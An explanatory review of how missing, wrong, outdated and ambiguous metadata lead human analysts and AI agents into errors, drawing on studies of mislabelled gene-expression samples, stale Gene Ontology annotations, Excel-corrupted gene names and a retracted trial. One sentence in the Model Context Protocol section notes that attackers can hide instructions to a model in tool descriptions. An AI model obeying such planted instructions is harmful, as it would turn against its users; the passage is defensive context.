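# How metadata quality affects errors by people and AI agents in scientific data analysis

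## What metadata do in a data analysis, and how a defect becomes an error

Metadata are information about what data mean and where they came from, such as column names, units, codes, sample labels, version numbers and written descriptions. *From Data Creator to Data Reuser* (Borgman and Groth, 2024) gives the common loose definition, "data about data". Scientists depend on metadata whenever they analyse measurements that somebody else collected, and missing or false metadata can lead them to draw wrong conclusions from sound measurements. AI agents now do some of this work. In an agent, a language model plans an analysis, writes the code, reads the results and continues from there. Agents read the same labels as people, so the same defects can mislead them, though not necessarily as often or in the same way.

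The table below takes four columns from an imaginary drug trial with three patients.

| Column in the file | What the entries show by themselves | What only the metadata show |
|---|---|---|
| `temp`: 37.1, 38.6, 36.9 | The second reading is the highest | The unit, and whether the nurse took the reading before or after the dose |
| `sex`: 1, 2, 2 | The first patient differs from the other two | Whether 1 stands for male or female |
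| `age`: 41, 99, 36 | One entry is far above the others | Whether 99 is an age or a code for "no answer" |
| `group`: A, B, A | There are two groups | Which group took the drug |

An analyst can compute a good deal from the entries alone, such as that group A is 1.6 degrees cooler than group B, without knowing which group took the drug. Swapping the two group labels doesn't change the size of the difference or, in a full-sized trial, its statistical significance, but it makes a drug that lowers fever appear to raise it.

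### Four defects

Metadata are *missing* when a description needed to use the data correctly was never recorded or never supplied. Sielemann, Hafner and Pucker (2020) note in *The reuse of public datasets in the life sciences* that public datasets often have incomplete information on experimental design, methods and conditions. A biologist who downloads measurements of plant gene activity without the growing temperature may mistake a response to heat for a difference between varieties.

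*Wrong* metadata were false from the start. For example, a technician swaps two tubes, and each patient's sample goes into the archive under the other patient's name. Sielemann and colleagues consider it almost impossible for an outside user of a public dataset to identify mislabelled and swapped samples.

A description is *stale* when it was once right but no longer matches the data or current knowledge. For example, gene annotations name the gene on a stretch of DNA and describe its function. Biologists revise them as the consensus changes, but an old copy on someone's hard disk still has the old names.

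The remaining defect is *ambiguous* metadata, which can be read in two or more ways that give different results. For example, chemists use "ppm" (parts per million) both by volume and by mass. Carbon dioxide at 420 ppm by volume in air is about 638 ppm by mass, so an analyst who picks the wrong reading is off by a factor of about 1.5. This could also be called missing metadata, because "by volume" was left out, and the line between the two defects is not sharp. But an analyst can see that a unit field is empty, whereas "ppm" looks complete.

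All four differ from errors in the data values. A thermometer that reads two degrees high produces bad data even when the label is correct, and so does contamination. Sielemann and colleagues cite a study that found possible human DNA in 72% of 202 published metagenomes, which are collections of DNA from all the organisms in a sample. As a rough test, a defect is in the metadata if it can be corrected without altering or discarding any measurements.

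### From defect to published error

A defect does no harm in a file that nobody uses. Before it can produce a published error, the dataset has to contain the defect, the analyst has to act on it, and every check has to miss the result. Write D for the presence of the defect, A for the analyst acting on it and U for the error going uncaught. Then

P(published error) = P(D) × P(A | D) × P(U | D and A)

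where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that one dataset in ten has a swapped label, that half of the analysts who use such a dataset rely on that label, and that checks miss four out of five of the resulting errors. The product is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, so 4% of analyses end in a published error from this one source. Halving any of the three probabilities halves the total, whether the improvement comes from the archive, the analyst or the reviewer.

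Each study of metadata errors measures only one or two of these probabilities. An audit of an archive estimates how common a defect is, but not whether anyone relied on it. Planting a defect in a clean dataset sets P(D) to 1, so the experiment's error rate reflects what analysts do with the defect and whether they catch their own mistakes. The rate in ordinary work should be lower, because many datasets are sound. Multiplying figures from different studies makes sense only if they concern the same kind of defect, because a swapped label might mislead analysts nearly every time and an absurd unit almost never.

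Software stops on a malformed file, and a co-author may question a strange graph, but Sielemann and colleagues point out that peer review rarely covers datasets and their descriptions. Analysts therefore have to catch many of the errors themselves, and their success depends on whether the wrong result looks wrong.

Take a column of 100 ages, in which 95 people have an average age of 40 and five people gave no answer. Survey teams often enter a number in place of a missing answer. Such a number is a missing-value code, and its meaning belongs in the codebook, the document that lists a dataset's variables and what each value stands for. An analyst without the codebook averages the whole column. If the team used 99, the mean is

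(95 × 40 + 5 × 99) / 100 = 42.95

and if it used −9999, the mean is

(95 × 40 − 5 × 9999) / 100 = −461.95.

The analyst's same mistake produced an average age of minus 462 in one case and 42.95 in the other. The first is a *loud error*, a failure that is visible as a crash, a warning or an absurd value. The second is a *silent error*, a wrong result with no crash, warning or implausible value, and it is off by almost three years.

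A filter that rejects ages outside the range 0 to 120 removes every −9999 but keeps every 99, and deleting the 99s would also delete any real 99-year-olds. How noticeable the error is depends on the calculation as much as on the code. Even with −9999, the median age looks ordinary, unlike the mean, because five extreme values at the bottom of the column move its midpoint by only two or three places. A count of people under 18 would rise by five without any obvious sign of error.

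Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), who build agents for climate science, argue in *From FAIR to AWARE* that the rate of such silent errors, where the output is wrong but plausible, is the most important thing to measure before anyone scales these agents up. In one of their examples, climate models divide the globe into different kinds of grid. If the description of the grid is incomplete, the files still load as ordinary arrays of numbers, but any regional average computed from them is wrong.

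They also describe an evaluation by Zhou and colleagues in which an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins. The agent produced a polished figure with values within a few per cent of the correct ones, but it had left out the weighting for the share of each grid cell that is land. The agent had the descriptions it needed, and its script even located the variable for cell area, so the metadata were not at fault. An experimenter therefore needs a comparison run with the metadata intact to attribute an error to a metadata defect.

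### How an AI agent analyses data

Anthropic's 2025 guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". The model only takes in and produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the commands the model writes and adds their output to the text for the next round. The context is all the text the model receives in a given round: instructions, tool descriptions, the user's question, and earlier commands and their results.

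*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its own harness, on a benchmark of 104 questions over 17 datasets. Gemini's harness had four tools, for listing the databases, querying a database, running Python code and returning an answer. One question asks which English-language books in the category "Literature & Fiction" have a perfect average rating of 5.0.

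The context starts with the question, a description of two databases with their tables and columns, and, in the main runs, some hints about quirks in the data. The agent can then list tables and print sample rows, which adds more column names and some values to the context. The book identifier is named `book_id` in one database and `purchase_id` in the other, and its values have different prefixes in each. The language has no column of its own and is in the free text of a column named `details`. So the agent has to write code that reconciles the identifiers, joins the two tables, extracts the language and averages the ratings. The harness runs the code and adds the output or error message to the context, and the loop repeats until the agent returns an answer.

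Nearly every step of a data analysis involves interpreting metadata. An AI agent has to recognize, for instance, that `purchase_id` identifies a book and not a purchase. If it gets this wrong, the mistake stays in its context and later code may build on it. Ma and colleagues found that exploration, meaning schema lookups and sample queries, made up 51% of the tool calls by GPT-5.5, 39% by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22% by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

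Most of the data never enter the context. In the same benchmark, the harness wrote any tool result longer than 10,000 characters to disk, where the agent could read it back. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, examines large files with `head` and `tail`, commands that print the first and last lines. This saves space, but the agent can miss important values. If the five 99s in the column of ages are placed at random among the 100 rows, there is about a 58% chance that the first ten rows contain none of them. An agent that reads only those rows, or a person who glances only at the top of the spreadsheet, will more often than not calculate the average without having seen a 99.

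File and folder names and locations also serve as metadata. In Anthropic's example, an agent will infer a different purpose for a file named `test_utils.py` depending on whether it is in a folder of tests or a folder of core code. Timestamps can hint at which of two versions is current. These clues are useful, but nobody wrote them as documentation, and a folder named `final` may not hold the final data.

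### Schemas, tool descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

A *schema* formally defines the names, types and relations in a database or in a tool's inputs and outputs. It can specify that `temp` holds decimal numbers without specifying the unit. A *tool description* is the text and schema from which an agent learns what a tool does and which arguments it takes. In its documentation, Anthropic asks developers to explain in detail, in plain text, what the tool does, when to use it and how it behaves. The wording affects the calls an agent makes, because the agent may never see the tool's code and often has little other information about it.

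Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling external tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced it in 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, has governed it since December 2025 (Kuznetsov and colleagues). In July 2026 its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

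The Model Context Protocol specification requires a tool to have a name and an input schema, but the description and output schema are optional. A developer can therefore publish a tool named `get_temperature`, with a single argument `station`, without stating whether it returns degrees Celsius or kelvin. Under the specification, a malformed request produces a protocol error, and a date in the wrong format or a value out of range produces a tool execution error, which the model can read and correct. Neither error occurs when an agent makes a well-formed call to the wrong station or mistakes a kelvin reading for Celsius, although 290 would soon look implausible as an air temperature in Celsius.

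Tool descriptions also differ from an ordinary codebook because an attacker can hide instructions to the model in them, a form of prompt injection. The specification requires software that connects to a tool server to treat the server's annotations about tool behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

### FAIR data and tacit knowledge

*The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues, 2016) sets out principles for making research data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, for machines as well as people. This requires permanent identifiers, retrieval through standard protocols, shared vocabularies and formats, and metadata detailed enough for other researchers to reuse the data.

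Data can meet the FAIR principles and still mislead. Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that FAIR assumes a reader who brings tacit knowledge wherever the documentation is ambiguous. Tacit knowledge here is what a colleague of the data's creator knows and never wrote down. The colleague might know that the sensor on the south wall reads high on sunny afternoons, or that the spring samples spent a night outside the freezer. Borgman and Groth observe that many people make decisions while creating a dataset and can document only some of them, so the creators know best what it contains. Borgman and Groth also borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between "knowledge that" and "knowledge how". Knowing that a dataset exists may be enough to find it, but interpreting it can take knowledge of how things in that field work.

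Some of this information could be written down but usually is not. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite a survey of 4,041 data papers, which are articles written to describe a dataset. The papers commonly documented how the data were collected, but only 8% stated limits on how far the data generalise.

A scientist who runs into such a gap can ask the creator, but a fully autonomous agent cannot, and Kuznetsov and colleagues treat it as the extreme case of a distant user. The contrast is weaker for an agent that works alongside a scientist and can pass the question on. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that humans, unlike machines, have an intuitive sense of meaning and can pick up contextual cues from page layouts and narrative notes. That difference has since narrowed, because language models also read narrative notes and have learned many published conventions. These may well include the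 common use of 99 in a column of ages to mean "no answer". But models cannot have learned conventions and facts that nobody published. In climate science, according to Kuznetsov and colleagues, these include which datasets one can validly compare and which versions of a simulation have known defects, and they doubt that larger models alone will close the gap.

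## Missing and wrong labels in research archives, and what they did to human reanalyses

Evidence on how bad labels harm reanalyses of archived data falls into three levels. Level one is a count of how often a defect occurs. Level two is a particular wrong conclusion traced to the defect. Level three is a comparison of one analysis run with bad and good metadata, all else being equal. Most of the published work is at level one.

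### What the archives leave out

The Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO) is a large public archive of gene activity measurements. In *The systematic assessment of completeness of public metadata accompanying omics studies*, Huang, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025) looked for six basic attributes: organism, tissue, sex, age, the strain of laboratory animals, and the race, ethnicity or ancestry of human subjects. For 253 randomly chosen studies, they manually compared the papers with the archive records. On average, 74.8% of the attributes appeared in either the paper or the archive record, and only 11.5% of the studies gave all of them.

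They also ran a script over the GEO records of 61,950 studies, which included about 2.2 million samples. The shares of samples with each attribute were as follows.

| Attribute | Human samples | Other organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | 100% | 100% |
| Tissue | 99.9% | 100% |
| Age | 19% | 37.4% |
| Sex | 13.8% | 24.2% |
| Race, ethnicity or ancestry | 4.2% | not applicable |
| Strain | not applicable | 56.7% |

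Human samples are on average 47% complete across their five attributes, but organism and tissue account for most of that, and the other three average 12%. Going by these records, a biologist could use about one human sample in seven to compare men with women. The script read only GEO's standard record files, so it missed anything depositors had put in a spreadsheet or a supplement. *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data* (Flynn, Chang and Altman, 2021) found that sex labels were missing somewhat less often in refine.bio, a collection of reprocessed public datasets, where 70.7% of human microarray samples had none.

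The original paper doesn't always supply the missing labels. Huang and colleagues found that for half of the human samples with known sex, age or ancestry, the information existed only as a summary of the whole study. Readers can't use a summary such as "ten men and nine women took part" to work out which sample came from whom. *Enriching Public Pathogen Genomic Records With Patient Metadata* describes an attempt to use published articles to add patient details to public records of virus genomes. Of 1,082 candidate articles, 21 met all the screening criteria.

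Proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins, has similar gaps. For *lesSDRF is more* (Claeys, Van Den Bossche and colleagues, 2023), seven biotechnology students compared 241 projects in the PRIDE archive with their published articles. They looked for the species, the tissue and technical details such as the instrument and the enzyme that cut up the proteins. Both the archive and the articles had major gaps, and their details often didn't match, especially for tissue, which the archive sometimes listed only as "cell culture". PRIDE accepts a standard table that links each data file to its sample, but submitters had supplied one for only 156 of 9,671 datasets (1.6%) since the archive introduced it in mid-2022.

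In *Impact of non-standardized reporting on reproducibility, usability, and integration*, Bustos, Song and colleagues (2026) counted the studies they could use to build a reference collection of the bacteria in healthy people's upper throats. Two reviewers read 227 papers in full and found 148 with suitable samples, of which 78 described their methods well enough for someone else to repeat them. Only 33 of those 78 had usable metadata. In 28, the deposited files didn't record who was ill, so nobody could separate patients from healthy controls. In another nine, the files gave a different sample source from the methods section.

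In *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2025) surveyed 4,041 data papers from two journals, *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*. They used the language model GPT-3.5 to search each paper for a list of items. Only 8% of the papers stated limits on how far the data generalise. Only 17 papers had a maintenance policy, such as a schedule for updates, which matters for descriptions that go out of date.

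A manual check of about 1% of the papers confirmed the software's results on stated limits in roughly 95% of cases. An error rate of 5% is large relative to a finding of 8%, so the true share could be several percentage points higher or lower. This error is much too small to explain the difference between venues. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found stated limits in 65% of dataset papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that encourages authors to attach this kind of documentation.

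These audits count empty fields, which analysts can usually see. Bustos and colleagues left out studies that didn't report disease status, which gave them less data but not a wrong answer. The danger is greater when an analyst doesn't know that a field matters and pools the samples anyway. For example, researchers collect throat bacteria either with a swab or by suction. When Bustos and colleagues compared 317 swab samples with 391 suction samples, all from healthy infants, 27 of the 42 common types of bacteria differed in abundance. *Staphylococcus* was about 20 times as abundant in the suction samples. The swabs all came from one study and the suction samples from another, and the studies' different laboratory protocols may explain part of the difference. Someone who pooled the samples without collection labels could mistake this difference for an effect of disease.

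### How sex-specific genes expose a mislabelled sample

An incorrect label is harder to spot than a missing one. Sex is a partial exception, because gene activity data contain evidence of it. Female cells switch off one of their two X chromosomes using the gene *XIST*, which is normally silent in males. The genes *KDM5D* and *RPS4Y1* are on the Y chromosome, so they are active only in male cells.

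Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Whose sample is it anyway?*, applied this to 4,160 human samples in 70 public datasets that included both sexes. For each dataset, they

1. extracted the measured activity of the three genes in every sample;
2. ran a clustering algorithm that split the samples into two groups with similar values, without using the sex labels;
3. called the group with high *XIST* and low Y-gene activity female and the other group male;
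4. set aside any sample whose own balance of *XIST* against the Y genes contradicted its group, which removed 34 samples in all;
5. compared the remaining assignments with the sex labels and checked every mismatch by hand.

Toker and colleagues found 83 mismatched samples, or 2% of the total, spread over 32 of the 70 datasets (46%). The share of datasets is much higher than the share of samples because one error is enough to make a dataset affected, and the datasets had 59 samples on average. If errors occurred independently in 2% of samples, and every dataset had 59 samples, then 1 − 0.98^59, or about 70%, of the datasets would contain at least one. The real share is lower partly because dataset sizes vary, and probably also because errors come in clusters, since one swap can mislabel two samples. Toker and colleagues estimated, with 99% confidence, that at least 33% of studies in the whole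 archive are affected. This assumes the 70 datasets are typical, but they chose only datasets that had sex labels and came from two models of microarray.

If the errors arose when researchers uploaded their data, they would affect later users but not the original papers. Toker's team checked this against the 29 papers available for the 32 affected datasets. Twelve papers listed the sex of each subject, and all twelve had the same discrepant labels as the archive. Another 13 gave only totals, which matched the archive in ten papers. In the other three, the totals matched neither the archive nor the sexes inferred from gene expression. The last four papers gave no clear information. The team found no clear case in which the upload was the only problem.

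The remaining explanations are that someone recorded the wrong sex or mixed up the tubes. Toker and colleagues could tell these apart in one collection of brain samples, because four laboratories had analysed tissue from the same people and shared one set of records. An error in the records would have made the same person mismatch in all four datasets. Instead, one laboratory had one mismatch and another had five, all involving different people, and those people's samples looked correct in the other datasets. Most likely, someone mixed up the tubes in the laboratory or before shipping.

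Lohr, Hellwig and colleagues (2015), in *Identification of sample annotation errors in gene expression datasets*, had already found a similar pattern using a slightly different set of genes. Across 45 groups of patients, 1.1% of 4,913 people had the wrong sex label, and 18 groups (40%) had at least one such error. Sixteen of the 45 groups consisted of breast, ovarian or prostate cancer patients, nearly all of one sex, so swapping two samples within a group would rarely produce a wrong sex label.

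In 2021, Flynn and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They trained a statistical model to predict sex from genes on the X and Y chromosomes and applied it to 450,371 human and 245,107 mouse samples. Counting every mismatch between predicted and recorded sex would overstate the number of wrong labels, because the model also makes mistakes, so they tried two stricter counts.

Flynn and colleagues counted wrong sex labels in two ways. In 163 large human studies, they counted a label as wrong only if it disagreed with their own model and with two other methods, one of them Toker's. By this count, 4.7% of samples were mislabeled, and 35% of studies had at least one mislabeled sample. The other count included only mismatches with an estimated probability above 95%. It found wrong labels in 3.06% of human samples and 51.7% of mixed-sex human studies, compared with 2.04% and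 26% for mice. These results support Toker's estimate that somewhere between a third and a half of mixed-sex human studies contain at least one wrong label. Valtadoros, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale automated detection reveals pervasive sex imbalance in biomedical research*, inferred the sex of about 30,000 samples with curated labels, and the inferred sex matched the label for 97% of them. The other 3% includes both wrong labels and wrong inferences.

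Some mismatches have biological causes. *Reproducible autosomal gene expression changes* reports active *XIST* in 82 tumour samples from men, 62 of them testicular germ cell tumours. Cells grown in the laboratory often lose their Y chromosome, and Flynn and colleagues found that 38% of samples from male cell lines looked female. Tumours can't explain Toker's result, though, because the mismatch rate was 2.0% in both cancer and non-cancer samples.

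The test also misses swaps between two people of the same sex, because every sex label stays correct. In a study with equal numbers of men and women, these are about half of all random swaps. Lohr and colleagues concluded that the true rate of mix-ups is probably at least double the rate the test detects. By that reasoning, Toker's 2% implies a true rate of at least 4%, provided that the errors are swapped samples. If someone typed the wrong sex instead, the sample's other labels may be correct.

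### What a few swapped labels do to a comparison

Suppose that a trial compares two groups of equal size, A and B, whose true means are μA and μB, and that a share m of each group has the other group's label. The patients labelled A are now a mixture, with mean (1 − m)μA + mμB. Those labelled B have mean (1 − m)μB + mμA. Subtracting one from the other gives

observed difference = (1 − 2m)(μA − μB).

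The difference is multiplied by 1 − 2m, because each swap replaces a patient who belongs in a group with one who doesn't. The table applies this to a drug that truly lowers fever by 1 degree. The last column is for a trial that would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with correct labels, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. That column ignores the slight extra spread that mixing adds within each group.

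| Share swapped, m | Factor, 1 − 2m | Observed drop in fever | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 degree | 80% |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.96 degree | 77% |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 degree | 61% |

With half of each group swapped, the difference vanishes, and beyond that point its sign reverses.

The 2% row is roughly what Toker's figures imply for an average study, because if 4% of samples are mixed up at random, about half of them end up in the wrong treatment group. This error rate does little harm, and Toker and colleagues likewise thought that a single mixed-up sample would rarely change the conclusions of a well-powered study. Mix-ups matter more in small studies. With ten patients in each group, swapping one pair between groups makes m equal to 0.10 and shrinks the effect by a fifth.

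Random swaps mostly hide real effects. If the drug does nothing, the formula gives an expected difference of zero for any value of m. Errors can create a false effect if, for example, they depend on the group or affect a variable that the analyst is trying to adjust for. Suppose one treatment group has more women than the other. If some of the sex labels are wrong, adjusting for sex removes only part of the difference between men and women, and the rest looks like an effect of the drug.

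### Errors traced to their source

Lohr and colleagues investigated a mislabeled sample in their own lung cancer data. The patient was recorded as male, but the sample's gene activity indicated a woman. DNA from the frozen tissue confirmed that it came from a man, so the tissue bank had not made the mistake. When they measured the tissue's gene activity again, the result correlated at only 0.46 with the original measurement. The original measurement correlated at 0.99 with that of a woman in the same study. The laboratory had apparently measured her sample twice and recorded one of the results as his.

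To estimate how mislabelled and duplicated samples affect results, Lohr and colleagues searched six groups of lung cancer patients for genes whose activity predicted survival, then repeated the search without those samples. Between 12% and 53% of the genes that had been statistically significant no longer were, and other genes became significant for the first time. The largest loss came after removing eight of 82 patients.

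Those percentages probably overstate the harm. Removing any eight patients out of 82 would push some genes across the significance threshold, and Lohr and colleagues don't report removing the same number of correctly labelled patients for comparison. They also used a lenient threshold, p < 0.01, with no correction for testing many genes. If they tested all 22,277 measurements available for these patients, chance alone would produce about 223 significant results. The group with the largest loss had only 190 to begin with, so its list would be unstable even with perfect labels.

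Other reanalyses found wrong labels but did not show that they had changed a result. The *Consensus Pituitary Atlas*, a collection of data on the mouse pituitary gland, corrected five sex labels. Two of them came from a paper comparing how a high-fat diet affects males and females, but the correction doesn't show whether that paper's findings would change. *HCV- and HBV-mediated liver cancer converge on similar transcriptomic landscapes* found two pairs of samples in which the tumour and neighbouring tissue labels were swapped. It corrected these and excluded six samples with the wrong sex before running its analysis, so these errors did not affect its results.

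The best-known case of this kind involved research at Duke University on predicting sensitivity to chemotherapy. Baggerly and Coombes examined the research and worked to correct mix-ups in the data files. *Identification and Correction of Sample Mix-Ups in Expression Genetic Data* (Broman, Keller and colleagues, 2015) cites their work as "forensic bioinformatics".

### The same data with bad and good labels

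Broman and colleagues also provide one of the few comparisons at level three. They had crossed two strains of mice to find which stretches of DNA influence traits such as insulin level and gene activity. They became suspicious when they found 32 mice whose X chromosomes didn't match their recorded sex.

Some genes are so strongly affected by the DNA next to them that their activity reveals which version of that DNA a mouse carries. The team used these genes to predict each mouse's DNA from its tissue samples, then looked for the DNA sample that matched. At least 18% of the 554 DNA samples were involved in mix-ups, mostly because someone had pipetted them into a well one or two away from the correct one. The sex check had caught only about a third of these, since neighbouring wells often held samples from mice of the same sex.

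The team then ran the same analyses on the original and the corrected data. With the corrected labels, evidence of an influence on insulin exceeded a fixed threshold on nine chromosomes instead of four. The team also detected 37% more links between a gene's activity and distant DNA, and 7% more links to nearby DNA.

A longer list of findings isn't necessarily more accurate, and the team had used links between DNA and gene activity to make the corrections. Broman and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results, though they consider the risk small here. Coat colour is a cleaner test because the team didn't use it to make the corrections and biologists already know which gene determines it. The number of mice whose coat colour contradicted their recorded DNA fell from 47 to seven after the correction. The corrected data also left out some samples that the team couldn't verify, so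 relabelling wasn't quite the only change.

*DRAMS*, named after a program for realigning mixed-up samples, describes a similar comparison in human brain data. Correcting 201 mix-ups, 12.5% of the data, raised the number of detected links between DNA variants and molecular measurements by an average of 1.62-fold. In both datasets, wrong labels had hidden real associations, which fits the dilution formula. But both had several times the usual error rate, and the gain should be much smaller at an error rate of 2% or 3%.

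Both comparisons also concern swapped samples in genetics. The audits of missing metadata did not have analysts answer the same question with and without a description, and none of these studies gave a group of scientists a mislabelled dataset to see how many would notice. The closest case is the mouse data, where the researchers noticed the problem because the X chromosomes of 32 mice did not match their labels.

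## Outdated annotations and ambiguous codes as causes of human error

Gene annotations can become outdated even when the measurements they describe stay the same. Biologists encounter this problem in *enrichment analysis*, which finds what a long list of genes has in common. Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026) estimate in *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* that about 10,000 articles a year use the method.

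### How an enrichment analysis goes out of date

Suppose a biologist has a list of 967 genes whose activity changes in people with influenza. The list is too long to interpret gene by gene, so software looks up each gene's known functions and tests whether any function appears more often than expected by chance. The most widely used source for these functions is the Gene Ontology, which consists of a vocabulary of functions, called terms, and a table that links terms to genes.

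Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, analysed a list of 967 genes linked to influenza with successive yearly versions of the Gene Ontology. Biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing interferon-gamma, a signalling protein, so the term "response to interferon-gamma" should be significant, but it was significant only with versions from 2012 onwards. The term didn't exist before March 2008, and until 2011 it was attached to 15 human genes, two of which were on the list, compared with 87 by 2012.

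If there are roughly 20,000 human genes, a random list of 967 will contain on average 15 × 967 / 20,000, or about 0.7, of the 15 genes. It will contain two or more about 16% of the time, so finding two is weak evidence. If the same proportion of the 87 genes were on the list, there would be about 12 matches. A random list would contain 4.2 on average, and 12 or more only about once in a thousand tries. The proportion of matching genes is the same in both cases, but the older table has too few genes to distinguish it from chance.

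The 2010 table was the best available at the time, but a biologist who missed the interferon response in 2015 because their software still contained it had made an avoidable error. Wadi and colleagues (2016) studied how common such errors were. Their paper, *Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis*, found that 67% of about 3,900 papers cited outdated software, which captured only 26% of the results available with current annotations. The preprint's figures, reported in The Molecular Ecologist's *Poorly updated databases will affect your results* (2016), were slightly worse, with 80% of papers from 2015 using outdated software that captured 20% of the results. Most of the problem came from DAVID, a free website that had not updated its Gene Ontology data since 2010 and accounted for 71% of the software citations in the preprint.

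These are counts of papers at risk. A paper's main conclusion can still be right even if its analysis missed three-quarters of the significant terms, especially if the missing terms are near-duplicates of the ones found.

Outdated annotations can also produce results that disappear when the annotations are updated. *FunSet*, which introduces another enrichment tool, describes a test on one list of suspected cancer genes with annotations from 2013 and 2018. The 2013 version gave 330 significant terms, of which 64 (about a fifth) were missing from the 2018 results. The 2018 version gave 630, of which 364 (58%) were new. Some of the losses may reflect corrections to the database. In one month in 2016, its curators removed almost 90,000 human annotations, mostly for proteins that nobody had reviewed, and added 260.

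All these comparisons hold the data fixed and change only the annotations, so the annotations cause the difference. Researchers disagree more about how much the difference matters. Tomczak and colleagues measured agreement between versions with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of terms two results share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of 20 terms with two in common score 2/38, or about 0.05. Across 104 disease gene lists, results from annotations dated 2010 or earlier had median scores between 0.04 and 0.1 when compared with the 2015 results.

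The index counts two terms as different even if they mean nearly the same thing. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* describes work by Groß and colleagues, who found enrichment results "surprisingly stable" once they counted similar terms as matches. Rankings can change more than the full results do. *Re-Annotation Is an Essential Step in Systems Biology Modeling* compares the pathways (sets of genes that work together) identified in an old dataset before and after its gene labels were updated. Of the 168 pathways identified with the old labels, 133 also appeared with the new ones, but the two top-ten lists had only two in common.

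Before 2011, though, the influenza analysis produced at most 15 significant terms. None of them came under the immune system or the response to a stimulus, so a biologist would have seen nothing close to the right answer.

A more recent case involves a highly cited 2020 paper on which human proteins the COVID-19 virus binds to. Chen, Takes and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution of the Gene Ontology*, found that the 2020 paper's enrichment analysis had used annotations from 2017. They reran it with versions from March 2020 and September 2023, and compared the top 20 terms for each of 17 viral proteins. With the 2020 version, at least 14 of the 20 terms stayed the same for 13 of the proteins. With the 2023 version, that was true of only four proteins, and Nsp9 kept only one of its 20 terms. Most of the change therefore came from knowledge that nobody had when the paper appeared,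 and less came from the avoidable use of 2017 annotations in 2020.

The Gene Ontology already tracks its changes and publishes them with each release, as *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* describes, but many biologists use a copy inside another tool. An outdated copy causes silent errors because it returns a table of terms and p-values that looks just like one from a current copy. Chen and colleagues note that papers rarely state the version. Ten years after Wadi's study, *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis* (2026) still warns that tools' different update schedules can lead people to use outdated annotations unintentionally. For example, Bora and colleagues report that the copy of KEGG, a pathway database, in the popular collection MSigDB has not changed since 2010.

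Gene names go out of date as well. Bora and colleagues cite a chip for measuring chemical marks on DNA that was released in 2016. Over the next eight years, 3,253 of its 22,588 gene names (14.4%) changed, and enrichment software may not recognize the old ones. Bora and colleagues recommend identifiers such as ENSG00000180096, which are less likely to change but mean nothing to a human reader.

### Genes that turn into dates

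The gene *SEPTIN1* used to be called *SEPT1*, which Excel was liable to convert to 1 September when someone typed the name or opened a file containing it. Excel could also convert both *MARCH1* and *MARC1* to 1 March, so the original name can't always be recovered from the date.

Biologists reported in 2004 that Excel was converting some gene names to dates. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016), the first large survey of the problem, found converted names in about a fifth of published papers with gene lists in accompanying Excel files. The survey received a lot of attention, but a follow-up, *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya and colleagues, 2021), found converted names in 30.9% of more than 11,000 papers from 2014 to 2020. The rate rose partly because the second survey also counted names that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers,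 its internal format for dates, but there was no sign that the warnings had solved the problem.

In 2020 the committee that approves human gene names renamed the affected genes instead of continuing to try to change researchers' habits. This protects new files if researchers use the new names, but it doesn't repair spreadsheets already in the archives. It also made *SEPT1* outdated in every file where the name had not been corrupted. Bora and colleagues still describe corrupted names as common in the Gene Expression Omnibus, and recommend a program that repairs both corrupted and outdated names.

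The biologist entered the metadata correctly, and software then corrupted them. Even a perfect codebook entry for *SEPT1* would not have prevented the conversion, although someone who compared the file with the codebook might have noticed a date among the genes. The error is much easier to miss in a list of twenty thousand names than in a list of twenty. It probably has little effect on conclusions in most cases, since it removes a handful of genes, but the surveys counted damaged files and don't show how many findings changed.

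### Treatment groups the wrong way round

A wrong code for a treatment group can reverse a trial's result. In 2018 a team at Johns Hopkins University published a trial of a support programme for patients in hospital with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They reported that patients in the programme averaged 0.72 further hospital stays and emergency visits for the disease over six months, compared with 1.40 under usual care. They retracted the paper the following year because a coding error had swapped the two groups. Patients in the programme had averaged 1.40, and those under usual care 0.72.

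Aboumatar and colleagues' *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* (2019) explains that the file recorded each patient's group as 1 or 2, and that somebody swapped the groups when converting these codes to 0 and 1 for the statistical analysis. This reversed the sign of the effect without changing its size. Both results were plausible, and the false one was what a team testing a support programme would have hoped to see.

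The analyst had run some test programs, but their output included only a variable called `arm`, without the group names, so it did not show that the groups were reversed. The authors found the error themselves, but only after NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, had reported the false result.

While redoing the whole analysis, they found a second coding error. Some patients who died after the six-month study period had no score on a quality-of-life questionnaire, where 100 is the worst possible score. The analysis gave them 100 instead of treating their scores as missing. The paper had reported that the programme improved the score by 6.69 points (p = 0.04). After both corrections, patients in the programme scored 5.18 points worse, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

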